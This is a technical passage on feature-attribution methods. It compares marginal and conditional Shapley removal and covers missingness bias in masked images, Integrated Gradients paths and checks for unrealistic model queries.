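$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Let $x_S$ be the kept features' values in the case being explained, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be a random draw of the absent features. If the features are discrete, marginal removal sums $f(x_S, u)\,p(u)$ over all possible values $u$ of the absent features, and conditional removal replaces $p(u)$ with $p(u \mid x_S)$. When features are independent, $p(u \mid x_S) = p(u)$, so the two rules give the same value function and the same Shapley values. Even when features are correlated, both rules return the model's average output with no features kept and $f(x)$ with all features kept,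 so their Shapley values sum to the same total.

One example is the model $f = x_1$, which ignores the second of its two features, $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree in 90% of cases. The value functions at the input (1, 1) are as follows.

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

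The two methods differ only when $x_2$ alone is kept. Marginal removal then draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where its average is 0.5. Conditional removal draws it only from cases with $x_2 = 1$, 90% of which have $x_1 = 1$. Under marginal removal, adding $x_2$ never changes the value, so the attributions are (0.5, 0). Under conditional removal, $x_2$ adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.2, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.3. The attributions are then (0.3, 0.2), which gives $x_2$ credit even though the model never uses it.

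If the features agree with probability $a$, conditional removal gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1.5 - a}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{a - 0.5}{2}.$$

At $a = 0.5$, the features are independent and the attributions are (0.5, 0), the same as under marginal removal. At $a = 1$, the attributions are (0.25, 0.25), so the feature the model uses and the one it ignores get equal credit.

### The case for marginal removal

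Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the 100% version of this example to argue that conditional removal is a mistake. They distinguish observing a value from setting it. Observing $x_2 = 1$ tells us that $x_1$ is probably 1 as well, but setting the second input to 1 and leaving the first alone has no effect on the output. Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting values, and Janzing and colleagues think an attribution should measure the effect of setting them.

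Effects like this are usually hard to work out, because a person's features influence one another in ways that nobody fully understands. Janzing and colleagues avoid the difficulty by separating the person's real features from the numbers that enter the program. In the real world, a longer career may raise someone's income. Inside the program, changing the number for job years leaves the number for income as it was. The absent inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and

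$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is marginal removal. The only causal knowledge it requires is that a program's inputs cause its output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues reverse this usual account. They argue that marginal removal is the right choice, and that attempts to bring it closer to conditional removal make it worse.

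They also tested both rules on linear models. They took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Marginal removal came much closer to this value on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. But this formula is exactly what marginal removal returns for a linear model. Treating it as the truth already assumes that marginal removal is correct, so the experiment adds little to the causal argument.

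### The case for conditional removal

Aas, Jullum and Løland, in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap between SHAP's definition and its software. If SHAP is defined by conditional removal but the software assumes independence, its attributions will be wrong for dependent features, and the remedy is to estimate the conditional distributions better.

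Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional quantity in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. Marginal removal combines values from different cases, and the result often lies off this manifold, where training never constrained the model's output. The attribution then depends partly on arbitrary model behaviour.

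A variant of the example shows how much it can depend on it. Suppose the two features always agree, and consider

$$f_K = x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2).$$

On every real case the bracket is zero, so $f_K$ and $x_1$ give identical outputs and no test on real data can distinguish them. Marginal removal at (1, 1) returns $\bigl((1+K)/2,\ -K/2\bigr)$, which is (0.5, 0) for $K = 0$ and (2, −1.5) for $K = 3$. Conditional removal returns (0.25, 0.25) for every $K$. A defender of marginal removal can reply that the formulas are different, since the input (1, 0) produces 1 when $K = 0$ and 4 when $K = 3$. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters when (1, 0) never occurs in real data.

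The choice of removal method can matter a great deal in an audit. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex input with a formula in those features. The new model makes the same decisions, but its marginal attribution for sex is zero because it never uses the sex input. Frye and colleagues tried a practical version of this on US census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex input. The new network was just as accurate as the old one and gave the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Its marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, whereas conditional removal gave similar attributions for both networks.

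Frye and colleagues describe this as detecting hidden dependence on sex, but a non-zero conditional value indicates only that the output is associated with sex. It doesn't establish that the network has reconstructed sex from other inputs. A network that reads only working hours would also get a non-zero value if the men and women in the data work different hours. Finding the reason for the association requires further work.

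Their test on outliers has a clearer standard of correctness. They simulated cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden variable that is either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a common outlier detector, identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Marginal removal failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was minimal and for two thirds at the highest noise level. It failed because it mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created new outliers. Conditional removal failed far less often. Unlike the linear test by Janzing and colleagues, this one doesn't take its correct answer from either formula. However, an outlier by definition breaks the data's usual pattern, so the task suits a method that takes that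 pattern into account.

If the model $f$ matches the true probability of a label $y$, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given only the features in $S$. Each conditional attribution then measures how much the feature helps to predict the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the answers, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over cases.

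### Which axioms each rule keeps

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem doesn't specify which removal rule to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) examined which of the desirable properties of Shapley values still hold once a removal rule connects the model to the game. Its Dummy axiom requires that a feature get zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal removal satisfies this axiom, but conditional removal violates it, as the attribution of 0.2 to $x_2$ shows.

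Janzing and colleagues explain why this is compatible with the theorem. The theorem is about the value function $v$ and guarantees nothing about features that $f$ itself ignores. Under conditional removal, $v$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when $x_2$ is added to the empty set, so $x_2$ does contribute in the game.

Neither rule satisfies symmetry, if that means equal credit for two features with the same role in the model and the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is $f = x_1 + x_2$ with independent features that each equal 1 or 2. If $x_1$ equals 2 in 90% of cases and $x_2$ in 50%, the attributions at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5 under both rules. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average.

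| Property | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes |
| Attributions for a sum of models are the sum of their attributions | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for a feature that the model ignores | Yes | No |
| Equal credit for equal values in equal roles | Not in general | Not in general |
| Same attributions for models that agree on all realistic inputs | No | Yes |

No removal rule can satisfy both the third and the last property while preserving completeness. When the two features always agree, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same output on all realistic inputs, so the last property requires them to have the same attributions. But the third property requires (0.5, 0) for $x_1$ and (0, 0.5) for $x_2$.

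### Two applications that favour different rules

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the application. It calls marginal removal true to the model and conditional removal true to the data, and gives an example for each.

Chen and colleagues first considered people who want to improve their chances of getting a loan. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that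 the model barely used, and changing these had little effect.

The result was almost inevitable, as Chen and colleagues' explanation shows. In a linear model, the marginal attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the change this test measures. The test also only changes numbers on a form, so it doesn't cover what happens when an applicant really raises her income, which may change her savings and debts as well.

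Their second application is a search for genes that affect a drug's success. They took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets most coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. If the Lasso drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one instead, marginal removal gives the dropped gene no credit. Conditional removal spreads credit across the group, and its top-ranked genes included more of the 40 true genes than marginal removal's did at every list length.

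A researcher could also change the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and found that marginal removal then reflected the correlations better. So the gene search supports spreading credit over correlated features, and conditional removal is one way to do that.

In their health example, they fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, conditional removal spread substantial credit to it, even though the model didn't use it, and the other features got less.

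### The costs of both rules

Either removal rule has drawbacks, even when it is chosen to suit the application. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the decision a "catch-22". If the third feature is always the product of the first two, marginal removal still queries the model on inputs such as $(x_1, x_2, x_3')$. The model had no chance to learn about such inputs, and a later section covers the measured harm. Conditional removal requires a model of how all the features relate to one another, and its results depend on which features the user chooses to list.

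In the 90% example, the conditional attributions depend on which features are listed. Adding a third feature that exactly copies $x_2$ changes them from (0.3, 0.2) to about (0.233, 0.133, 0.133), although the model still reads only $x_1$. Credit moves from $x_1$ to the two copies, which together have 0.267 where $x_2$ alone had 0.2. Marginal removal gives (0.5, 0, 0). Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore get different numbers because one listed a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

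As a remedy, Frye and others proposed averaging only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the result for the original pair is (0.5, 0), and if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, it is (0.1, 0.4). An exact copy that comes after its cause gets nothing, which solves the problem of the extra feature. Kumar and colleagues object that the result now depends heavily on how much the user knows about the causes, and the two results here do differ widely.

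### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional removal requires the distribution of the removed features given each set of kept features, and with $d$ features there are $2^d$ such sets. The available estimators of these distributions fail in different ways.

**Exact matching** uses only cases that match the explained case on the kept features. It worked for the ten yes-or-no answers in the drug survey. With continuous features, often the only exact match is the explained case, if it is in the sample. Every non-empty set of kept features then has the value $f(x)$, so the first feature added gets the entire total, and after averaging over orders every feature gets the same share. Nearly equal attributions can be a sign of this problem.

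**A Gaussian model**, one of the estimators that Aas and colleagues proposed, assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The absent features then also have a normal distribution, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S).$$

The formula is fast but captures only linear relationships. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero and $x_3 = x_1 x_2$, all three pairwise correlations are zero, so the Gaussian model treats the features as independent and generates the same impossible inputs as marginal removal.

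**Kernel weighting**, also from Aas and colleagues, uses all cases but gives case $i$ the weight $\exp(-D_i^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D_i$ is its distance from the explained case on the kept features. The user must choose $\sigma$. A very large $\sigma$ gives every case the same weight, which is marginal removal, and a very small one puts all the weight on the nearest case. With many features, even the nearest case may be far from the explained one.

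Frye and colleagues propose two estimators that use neural networks. One is a generative model that learns to fill in the absent features and can serve any number of models trained on the same data. The other is a surrogate, a network that receives an input with some features masked and learns to predict $f(x)$. The surrogate minimises the average of

$$\bigl(f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

over cases and subsets. The best possible $g(x_S)$ is the average of $f$ over cases that share the kept values, which is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. It needs about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative approach, but the user must train a new one for each model.

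The same squared error measures how well each estimator works. The last column gives the lowest achievable error where Frye and colleagues could calculate it. This minimum isn't zero because the kept features don't fully determine the output.

| Data | Marginal | Generative model | Surrogate | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone shellfish | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
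| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

On the drug survey, the surrogate closes about 97% of the gap between marginal removal and the optimum, while the generative model closes only half. On the other datasets the optimum is unknown, so a user can tell which estimator is better but not whether it is good enough. The marginal column is not evidence against marginal removal, because that method is not meant to estimate this quantity.

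A software setting can also remove features differently from how its label suggests. TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley method for decision trees, has a path-dependent setting that estimates conditional averages from the number of training cases in each branch. Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional but note that it always assigns zero attribution to features the trees don't use. When Frye and colleagues ran it on the drug survey, its results were closer to those of marginal removal than to those of conditional removal.

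### Proposals in between

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the causal meaning of marginal removal without its unrealistic inputs. Two of the three had defended marginal removal with Janzing. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the kept features, draws the absent ones as in marginal removal, and discards any draw outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

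$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

The user can define $\mathcal{Z}$ as the region where the data's density exceeds a threshold, or train a classifier to separate real cases from spliced ones. Either method is easier than estimating a conditional distribution for every subset. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output within $\mathcal{Z}$, and changing the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ doesn't affect them.

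However, the result depends on the probability threshold the user chooses for $\mathcal{Z}$. In the 90% example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have a probability of 0.05. With a threshold below 0.05, every input is in $\mathcal{Z}$ and ManifoldShap returns the marginal answer, (0.5, 0). With a threshold just above 0.05, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain. Keeping $x_2 = 1$ then forces $x_1 = 1$, and the answer becomes (0.25, 0.25), which is even further from the marginal answer than conditional removal's (0.3, 0.2). ManifoldShap guarantees zero attribution for a feature the model ignores only if membership in $\mathcal{Z}$ doesn't depend on that feature, but it usually does when features are strongly correlated. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses causal accuracy when realistic inputs occupy only a thin part of the space.

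They tested ManifoldShap on a model that returned $x_1$, using two features with a correlation of 0.85. Across 500 cases, marginal removal never ranked $x_2$ first, ManifoldShap did in 4%, and conditional removal did in more than 30%. They then made the model respond strongly to $x_2$ outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Marginal removal ranked $x_2$ first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap in about 10%. They also built a classifier for criminal-justice records that used only race on realistic inputs and irrelevant columns on all others. ManifoldShap usually ranked race first and never ranked an irrelevant column first. These results are encouraging, but the altered model changed its behaviour at the boundary of the same region $\mathcal{Z}$ that ManifoldShap used. An auditor would have to estimate the boundary without knowing where a developer had made the model's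 behaviour change.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues, in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), instead weight each output by how likely its input is. With a single baseline $x'$, their joint baseline method uses

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Unlikely inputs have a small $p$, so changing the model there has little effect on the attributions, and the method needs only one density function. But the attributions now explain the product $f \cdot p$. With baseline (0, 0), the 90% example gives (0.25, 0.20), which adds up to 0.45, the output of 1 times the probability 0.45 of the input (1, 1). Taufiq and colleagues, whose method competes with this one, construct a more damaging case. If two features are independent standard normal variables and $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$, so the only feature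 the model uses gets zero attribution. This counterexample follows directly from the formula, and it makes the method a poor choice for explaining $f$ itself.

### Does the choice matter to the people who use attributions?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of Shapley formulation affects people's decisions. Most of the team works at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. The study assigned eight formulations at random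 and showed them all in the same format.

The table gives odds ratios for four of the eight, with standard errors. A value above 1 means an improvement over no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and an improvement over the average explanation for clarity.

| Formulation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Marginal, each absent feature drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
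| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Background limited to a range of model outputs | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

None of the eight formulations reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions. Conditional removal raised their confidence the most, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that greater confidence without greater accuracy could encourage people to rely too much on the model. Participants found the explanations clearest when the calculation drew each absent feature separately, which ignores even the correlations among the absent features. The explanations in the last row, whose background included only cases with model outputs in a chosen range, confused participants more often than average.

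The accuracy results have wide margins. The 95% interval for conditional removal runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The conditional attributions were also poor estimates. They came from a network trained to predict Shapley values quickly, and its top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal removal. Some participants in the conditional condition therefore saw the wrong feature at the top of the chart. The study also left out ManifoldShap and methods that use causal knowledge because they are too slow for live fraud detection.

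The study is good evidence that changing the formulation won't make analysts much more accurate at case review. It doesn't show whether the choice matters in debugging and auditing, which require knowing which inputs the model reads. An analyst can judge well whether a payment is fraudulent without knowing this, but an engineer needs to know it to find a faulty input, and an auditor needs to know it to check whether the model uses a protected attribute.

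### Matching the rule to the question

In most cases, the user can choose by asking whether two models that give the same output on every realistic input should get the same attributions. Conditional removal is right if they should, and marginal removal is right if the user wants to distinguish the models.

| Question | Removal rule |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model read, and how does the output respond to them? | Marginal |
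| What would the score be if this entry on the form were different? | Marginal, or simply change the entry and run the model |
| Which features carry the information behind the model's predictions? | Conditional |
| Which measurements deserve study as possible causes of an outcome? | Conditional, or marginal with a model that spreads its coefficients |
| Do the decisions follow a protected attribute, even indirectly? | Both |
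| What would happen if this person really changed her income? | Neither without a causal model of the features |

If the protected attribute has a marginal value of zero and a large conditional value, that is a reason to look for features that stand in for it. A marginal value of zero alone should not clear a model, especially if its developer had a motive to hide something.

Users of conditional removal should publish the full list of features and the estimator, because either can change the result. Users of marginal removal should check how unrealistic the spliced inputs are. If they are very unrealistic but marginal removal still suits the question, ManifoldShap is worth trying with several boundaries for the data manifold.

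Sometimes the user can avoid the choice by treating correlated features as one. If the bank combines job years and income into a single feature, and the resulting features are all independent of one another, marginal and conditional removal give the same attributions. In the 90% example, the pair gets 0.5 under either rule, and the rules differ only in how they divide it. But after combining the features, the bank can no longer say how the credit divides within the pair.

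## Checking whether the model was queried on unrealistic inputs

Marginal removal and masking part of an image both query the model on inputs that never occur, and moving along an Integrated Gradients path can too. The attribution then depends partly on how the model behaves off the data manifold.

### Two models that agree on every real input

Suppose a machine has two heat sensors. Each reads 1 when the machine is hot and 0 otherwise, the two always agree, and the machine is hot half of the time. Compare two alarm models:

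$$f = x_1, \qquad g = x_1 + 10\,x_1(1 - x_2).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), the only inputs that occur. At (1, 0), however, $f$ returns 1 and $g$ returns 11.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training cases. Since $f$ and $g$ have the same error on every real case, more data from the same machine would not distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the architecture, the random initial weights and any penalty on complexity. A penalty on large coefficients would favour $f$, so the result isn't completely arbitrary. But no training case tests whether the output at (1, 0) is sensible.

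Real models leave far more room for unrealistic inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) studies a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant has three possible values, so there are about $10^{789}$ possible genotypes, but the dataset contains 217 people.

The table shows how the difference between $f$ and $g$ affects three attributions at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline for occlusion and Integrated Gradients.

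| Method | $f$ | $g$ | Unrealistic inputs it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 0) | (1, −10) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Marginal Shapley values | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (6, −5) | Every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

In the Shapley calculation for $g$, the value with only $x_1$ kept is the average of $g(1,0) = 11$ and $g(1,1) = 1$, which is 6. The value is 0.5 with no features or only $x_2$, and 1 with both. Adding $x_1$ therefore raises the value by 5.5 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Adding $x_2$ changes the value by 0 if it comes first and by −5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −2.5. For Integrated Gradients, the slopes of $g$ at the point $(t, t)$ are $1 + 10(1 - t)$ for $x_1$ and $-10t$ for $x_2$. Their averages along the line, 6 and −5, are the attributions.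 Both methods pass the completeness check on $g$, so that check does not detect the unrealistic inputs.

The plain gradient of $g$ at (1, 1) is (1, −10), even though this input is real. Each component measures how $g$ changes when one sensor's reading changes and the other's stays fixed, which moves the input off the manifold.

An analyst who has ruled out one route to unrealistic inputs still has to check the others. The model $h = x_1 + 12\,x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2$ equals $x_1$ at all four combinations of 0 and 1, so its occlusion and Shapley values are the same as those of $f$. Integrated Gradients gives it (−1, 2), because $h$ differs from $x_1$ at the fractional points on the path.

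### Missingness bias in masked images

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in predictions caused by masking itself, whatever the mask covers. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. With a random half of each photograph masked, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph full of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so that prediction describes the mask rather than what was photographed.

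Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues first blacked out the squares that a saliency map ranked lowest, so the loss of important content doesn't explain this result. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Filling the squares with the average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise the class of a fully blurred photograph.

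Suppose masking any patch lowers the raw score by 0.05, on top of the effect of losing the patch's content. If a patch's true contribution to the class score is −0.02, occlusion will report +0.03. An equal penalty for every patch can change signs like this but preserves the ranking. The ranking can change too if the penalty depends on the patch's position or on what else the mask covers.

Jain and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations depend on the colour used to fill masked patches. They used eight fill colours and 1,000 masked copies of each image, then compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction made with different fill colours agreed barely more than random explanations did.

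### Correcting the bias with MCal

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in medical models too. In one brain scan, a transformer network changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on masked inputs ($q_c$) and on complete ones ($p_c$):

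$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a model predicts four classes equally often on complete scans, but on masked scans predicts "healthy" 85% of the time and each other class 5% of the time, the KL divergence of the masked-scan frequencies from the complete-scan frequencies is about 0.80 nats. It is zero when the frequencies match. A low value doesn't guarantee good predictions. If masking makes the model swap two equally common classes, every prediction of either class changes, but the divergence is still zero.

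Their correction, MCal, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a linear layer that turns the raw scores $z$ into $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the class the model predicted for the complete input. With four classes, $W$ and $b$ have 20 parameters in total, and fitting them took at most five seconds in their tests. They recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction, because the bias grows as the mask covers more of the input. In the arithmetic example, the correction for inputs with $k$ masked patches would add $0.05k$ to the raw score, and occlusion would then return the true value of −0.02.

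Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for three sets of images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for two sets of exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for three tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning the whole model on masked inputs did. Fine-tuning left a divergence of about 0.006 on each table, while MCal reached 0.00002 on one. But this comparison favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each masked fraction, while a single fine-tuned model handled all of them. MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning when it used one correction for all fractions.

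MCal can't recover information that the network has lost. If masking makes a tumour scan and a healthy scan produce the same raw scores, their corrected scores will also be the same. The attribution also explains the model together with its correction, which may matter to an auditor who has to report on the deployed model. Sridhar and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP picked out more useful features on the brain scans after the correction. However, they tested this by running the corrected model on masked scans, the same setting MCal optimises for, so the result is weak evidence that the new rankings describe the original model better.

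### The inside of an Integrated Gradients path

In the genotype network, a path can pass through unrealistic inputs even when both of its endpoints are real. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, and the network looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each value. It has no embedding for half a copy, so there is no gradient to compute there. Integrated Gradients has to move between the embeddings instead, through points that correspond to no genotype.

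Niwarthana and colleagues compared the straight-line path with a path through real people's data. Their method links each person in the training data to the five most similar people and finds the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient. It then adds up gradients along the chain, so completeness still holds.

| Measurement along the path | Straight line | Chain of real people |
|---|---|---|
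| Total improbability (negative log-likelihood) | 41.7 | 12.3 |
| Average size of the gradient | 2.81 | 1.12 |
| Variance of the gradient from step to step | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The two paths also ranked the variants differently, with a rank correlation of 0.41 and only 38 of the top 100 variants in common. Across five random seeds, the straight-line rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another, compared with 0.83 for the chain rankings. This would be expected if training leaves the model's behaviour between real genotypes largely to chance. Averaging over several starting people probably explains part of the improvement, since Expected Gradients, which also averages but uses straight lines, reached 0.68.

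To test both methods against known answers, Niwarthana and colleagues planted 30 causal variants in simulated genotypes. With 2,000 people and variants that interact, the chain scored 0.57 at recovering the planted variants and the straight line scored 0.31, on a scale where chance gives 0.018 and perfect recovery gives 1. When each variant had its own separate effect, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. The choice of path matters little in that case because the effect of changing one variant doesn't depend on the others. With only 200 people, the scores for interacting variants fell to 0.19 and 0.11. The real dataset has close to 200 people, so neither method's ranking of individual variants in it is very reliable.

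The chain can be hard to build because each person on it must match both the patient and the healthy person at every variant where those two agree, which is about 1,040 of the 1,654 variants on average. Few of the 217 people are likely to qualify. When nobody does, the method uses the direct line between the patient and the healthy person instead.

### What other paths assume

Several other methods change the path without routing it through real cases. Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves the features with the smallest gradients first, assumes that steep regions contribute mostly noise. On the sensor model $g$, the gradient at (0, 0) is (11, 0), so a simple version of the method first moves $x_2$ to 1 and then $x_1$. The slopes along this route are 0 and 1, and the attribution is (1, 0), the same as for $f$. But the steep regions that the method avoids are not necessarily the unrealistic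 ones, and this route passes through (0, 1), which never occurs. The attribution is as expected only because $g$ happens to be well behaved there.

Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. The method assumes that blurring removes information in a natural order and that the network handles blurred images sensibly. The second assumption is plausible if the training data include such images. The method has no obvious equivalent for tabular data, such as records of loan applicants.

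*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) chooses the path based on the model's predictions. It assumes that a prediction with equal probability for every class represents "no evidence". The method starts at the real input and plans a series of predictions that ends at this uniform one. It then changes the input step by step to follow the plan, limiting how far the prediction and the input can move in each step. The planned route is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions that can be computed from the square roots of the probabilities. With two classes, a prediction that starts at 98% reaches 80% halfway along the route to 50%.

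FRInGe removes the need to choose a black or grey baseline, and on six ImageNet networks it clearly improved one evaluation score and was competitive on the others. But it doesn't require the intermediate images to be realistic. A network can also give a uniform prediction for an image in which a person still plainly sees the object, so a uniform prediction doesn't guarantee that the evidence is gone. The method may also stop at an image whose prediction isn't uniform. Completeness then holds relative to that image, and users should record the model's output there.

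A method can describe a new path and still query the model on the same inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) passes credit from a feature back to its causes, using a causal graph that the user supplies. This can help biologists find the genes that regulate others. But the method still evaluates the model at points on the straight line between the baseline and the input, so it doesn't address unrealistic inputs. It can also credit a feature that the model never reads.

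### Detecting unrealistic queries

The most direct check is to save the inputs the attribution software fed to the model and compare them with real cases that weren't used for training. For images or tables, looking at twenty saved inputs is a good start. The following measurements help when there are more inputs to check or when unrealistic ones are hard to spot by eye.

The distance from a query to its nearest training case is easy to compute, but it should be compared with the distance between real cases. In the genotype data, points on the straight line were on average 287 variants away from the nearest real person, about 1.4 times the 198 variants between real people and their own nearest neighbours. For images, distances between raw pixels can be misleading, because blacking out one of 196 squares changes about 0.5% of the pixels and so leaves the masked copy very close to its original.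 Distances between the network's internal features are often more informative, but they rely on the network under examination.

A density estimate can detect improbable combinations of values that are each common. Suppose two features are jointly normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The individual values in (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally common, but the first input has about 13,000 times the density of the second. This check depends on the accuracy of the density model. Some density models for images assign a higher probability to a plain grey picture than to a photograph, so a masked image could pass the check just because masking made it simpler.

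A third option is to train a classifier to separate real cases from queries and test it on examples it hasn't seen. All copies of one original should be kept together in either the training data or the test data. An accuracy near 50% on equal numbers of each suggests that the queries look real, or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. There can be a serious problem even when accuracy is only moderate. Suppose marginal removal keeps one of the two heat sensors and redraws the other, and half of the resulting queries contain an impossible disagreement. The best possible classifier recognises those but can't tell the other half from real readings, so it is right only 75% of the time. Checking the classifier's score for each query, as well as its overall accuracy, can help find the unrealistic ones.

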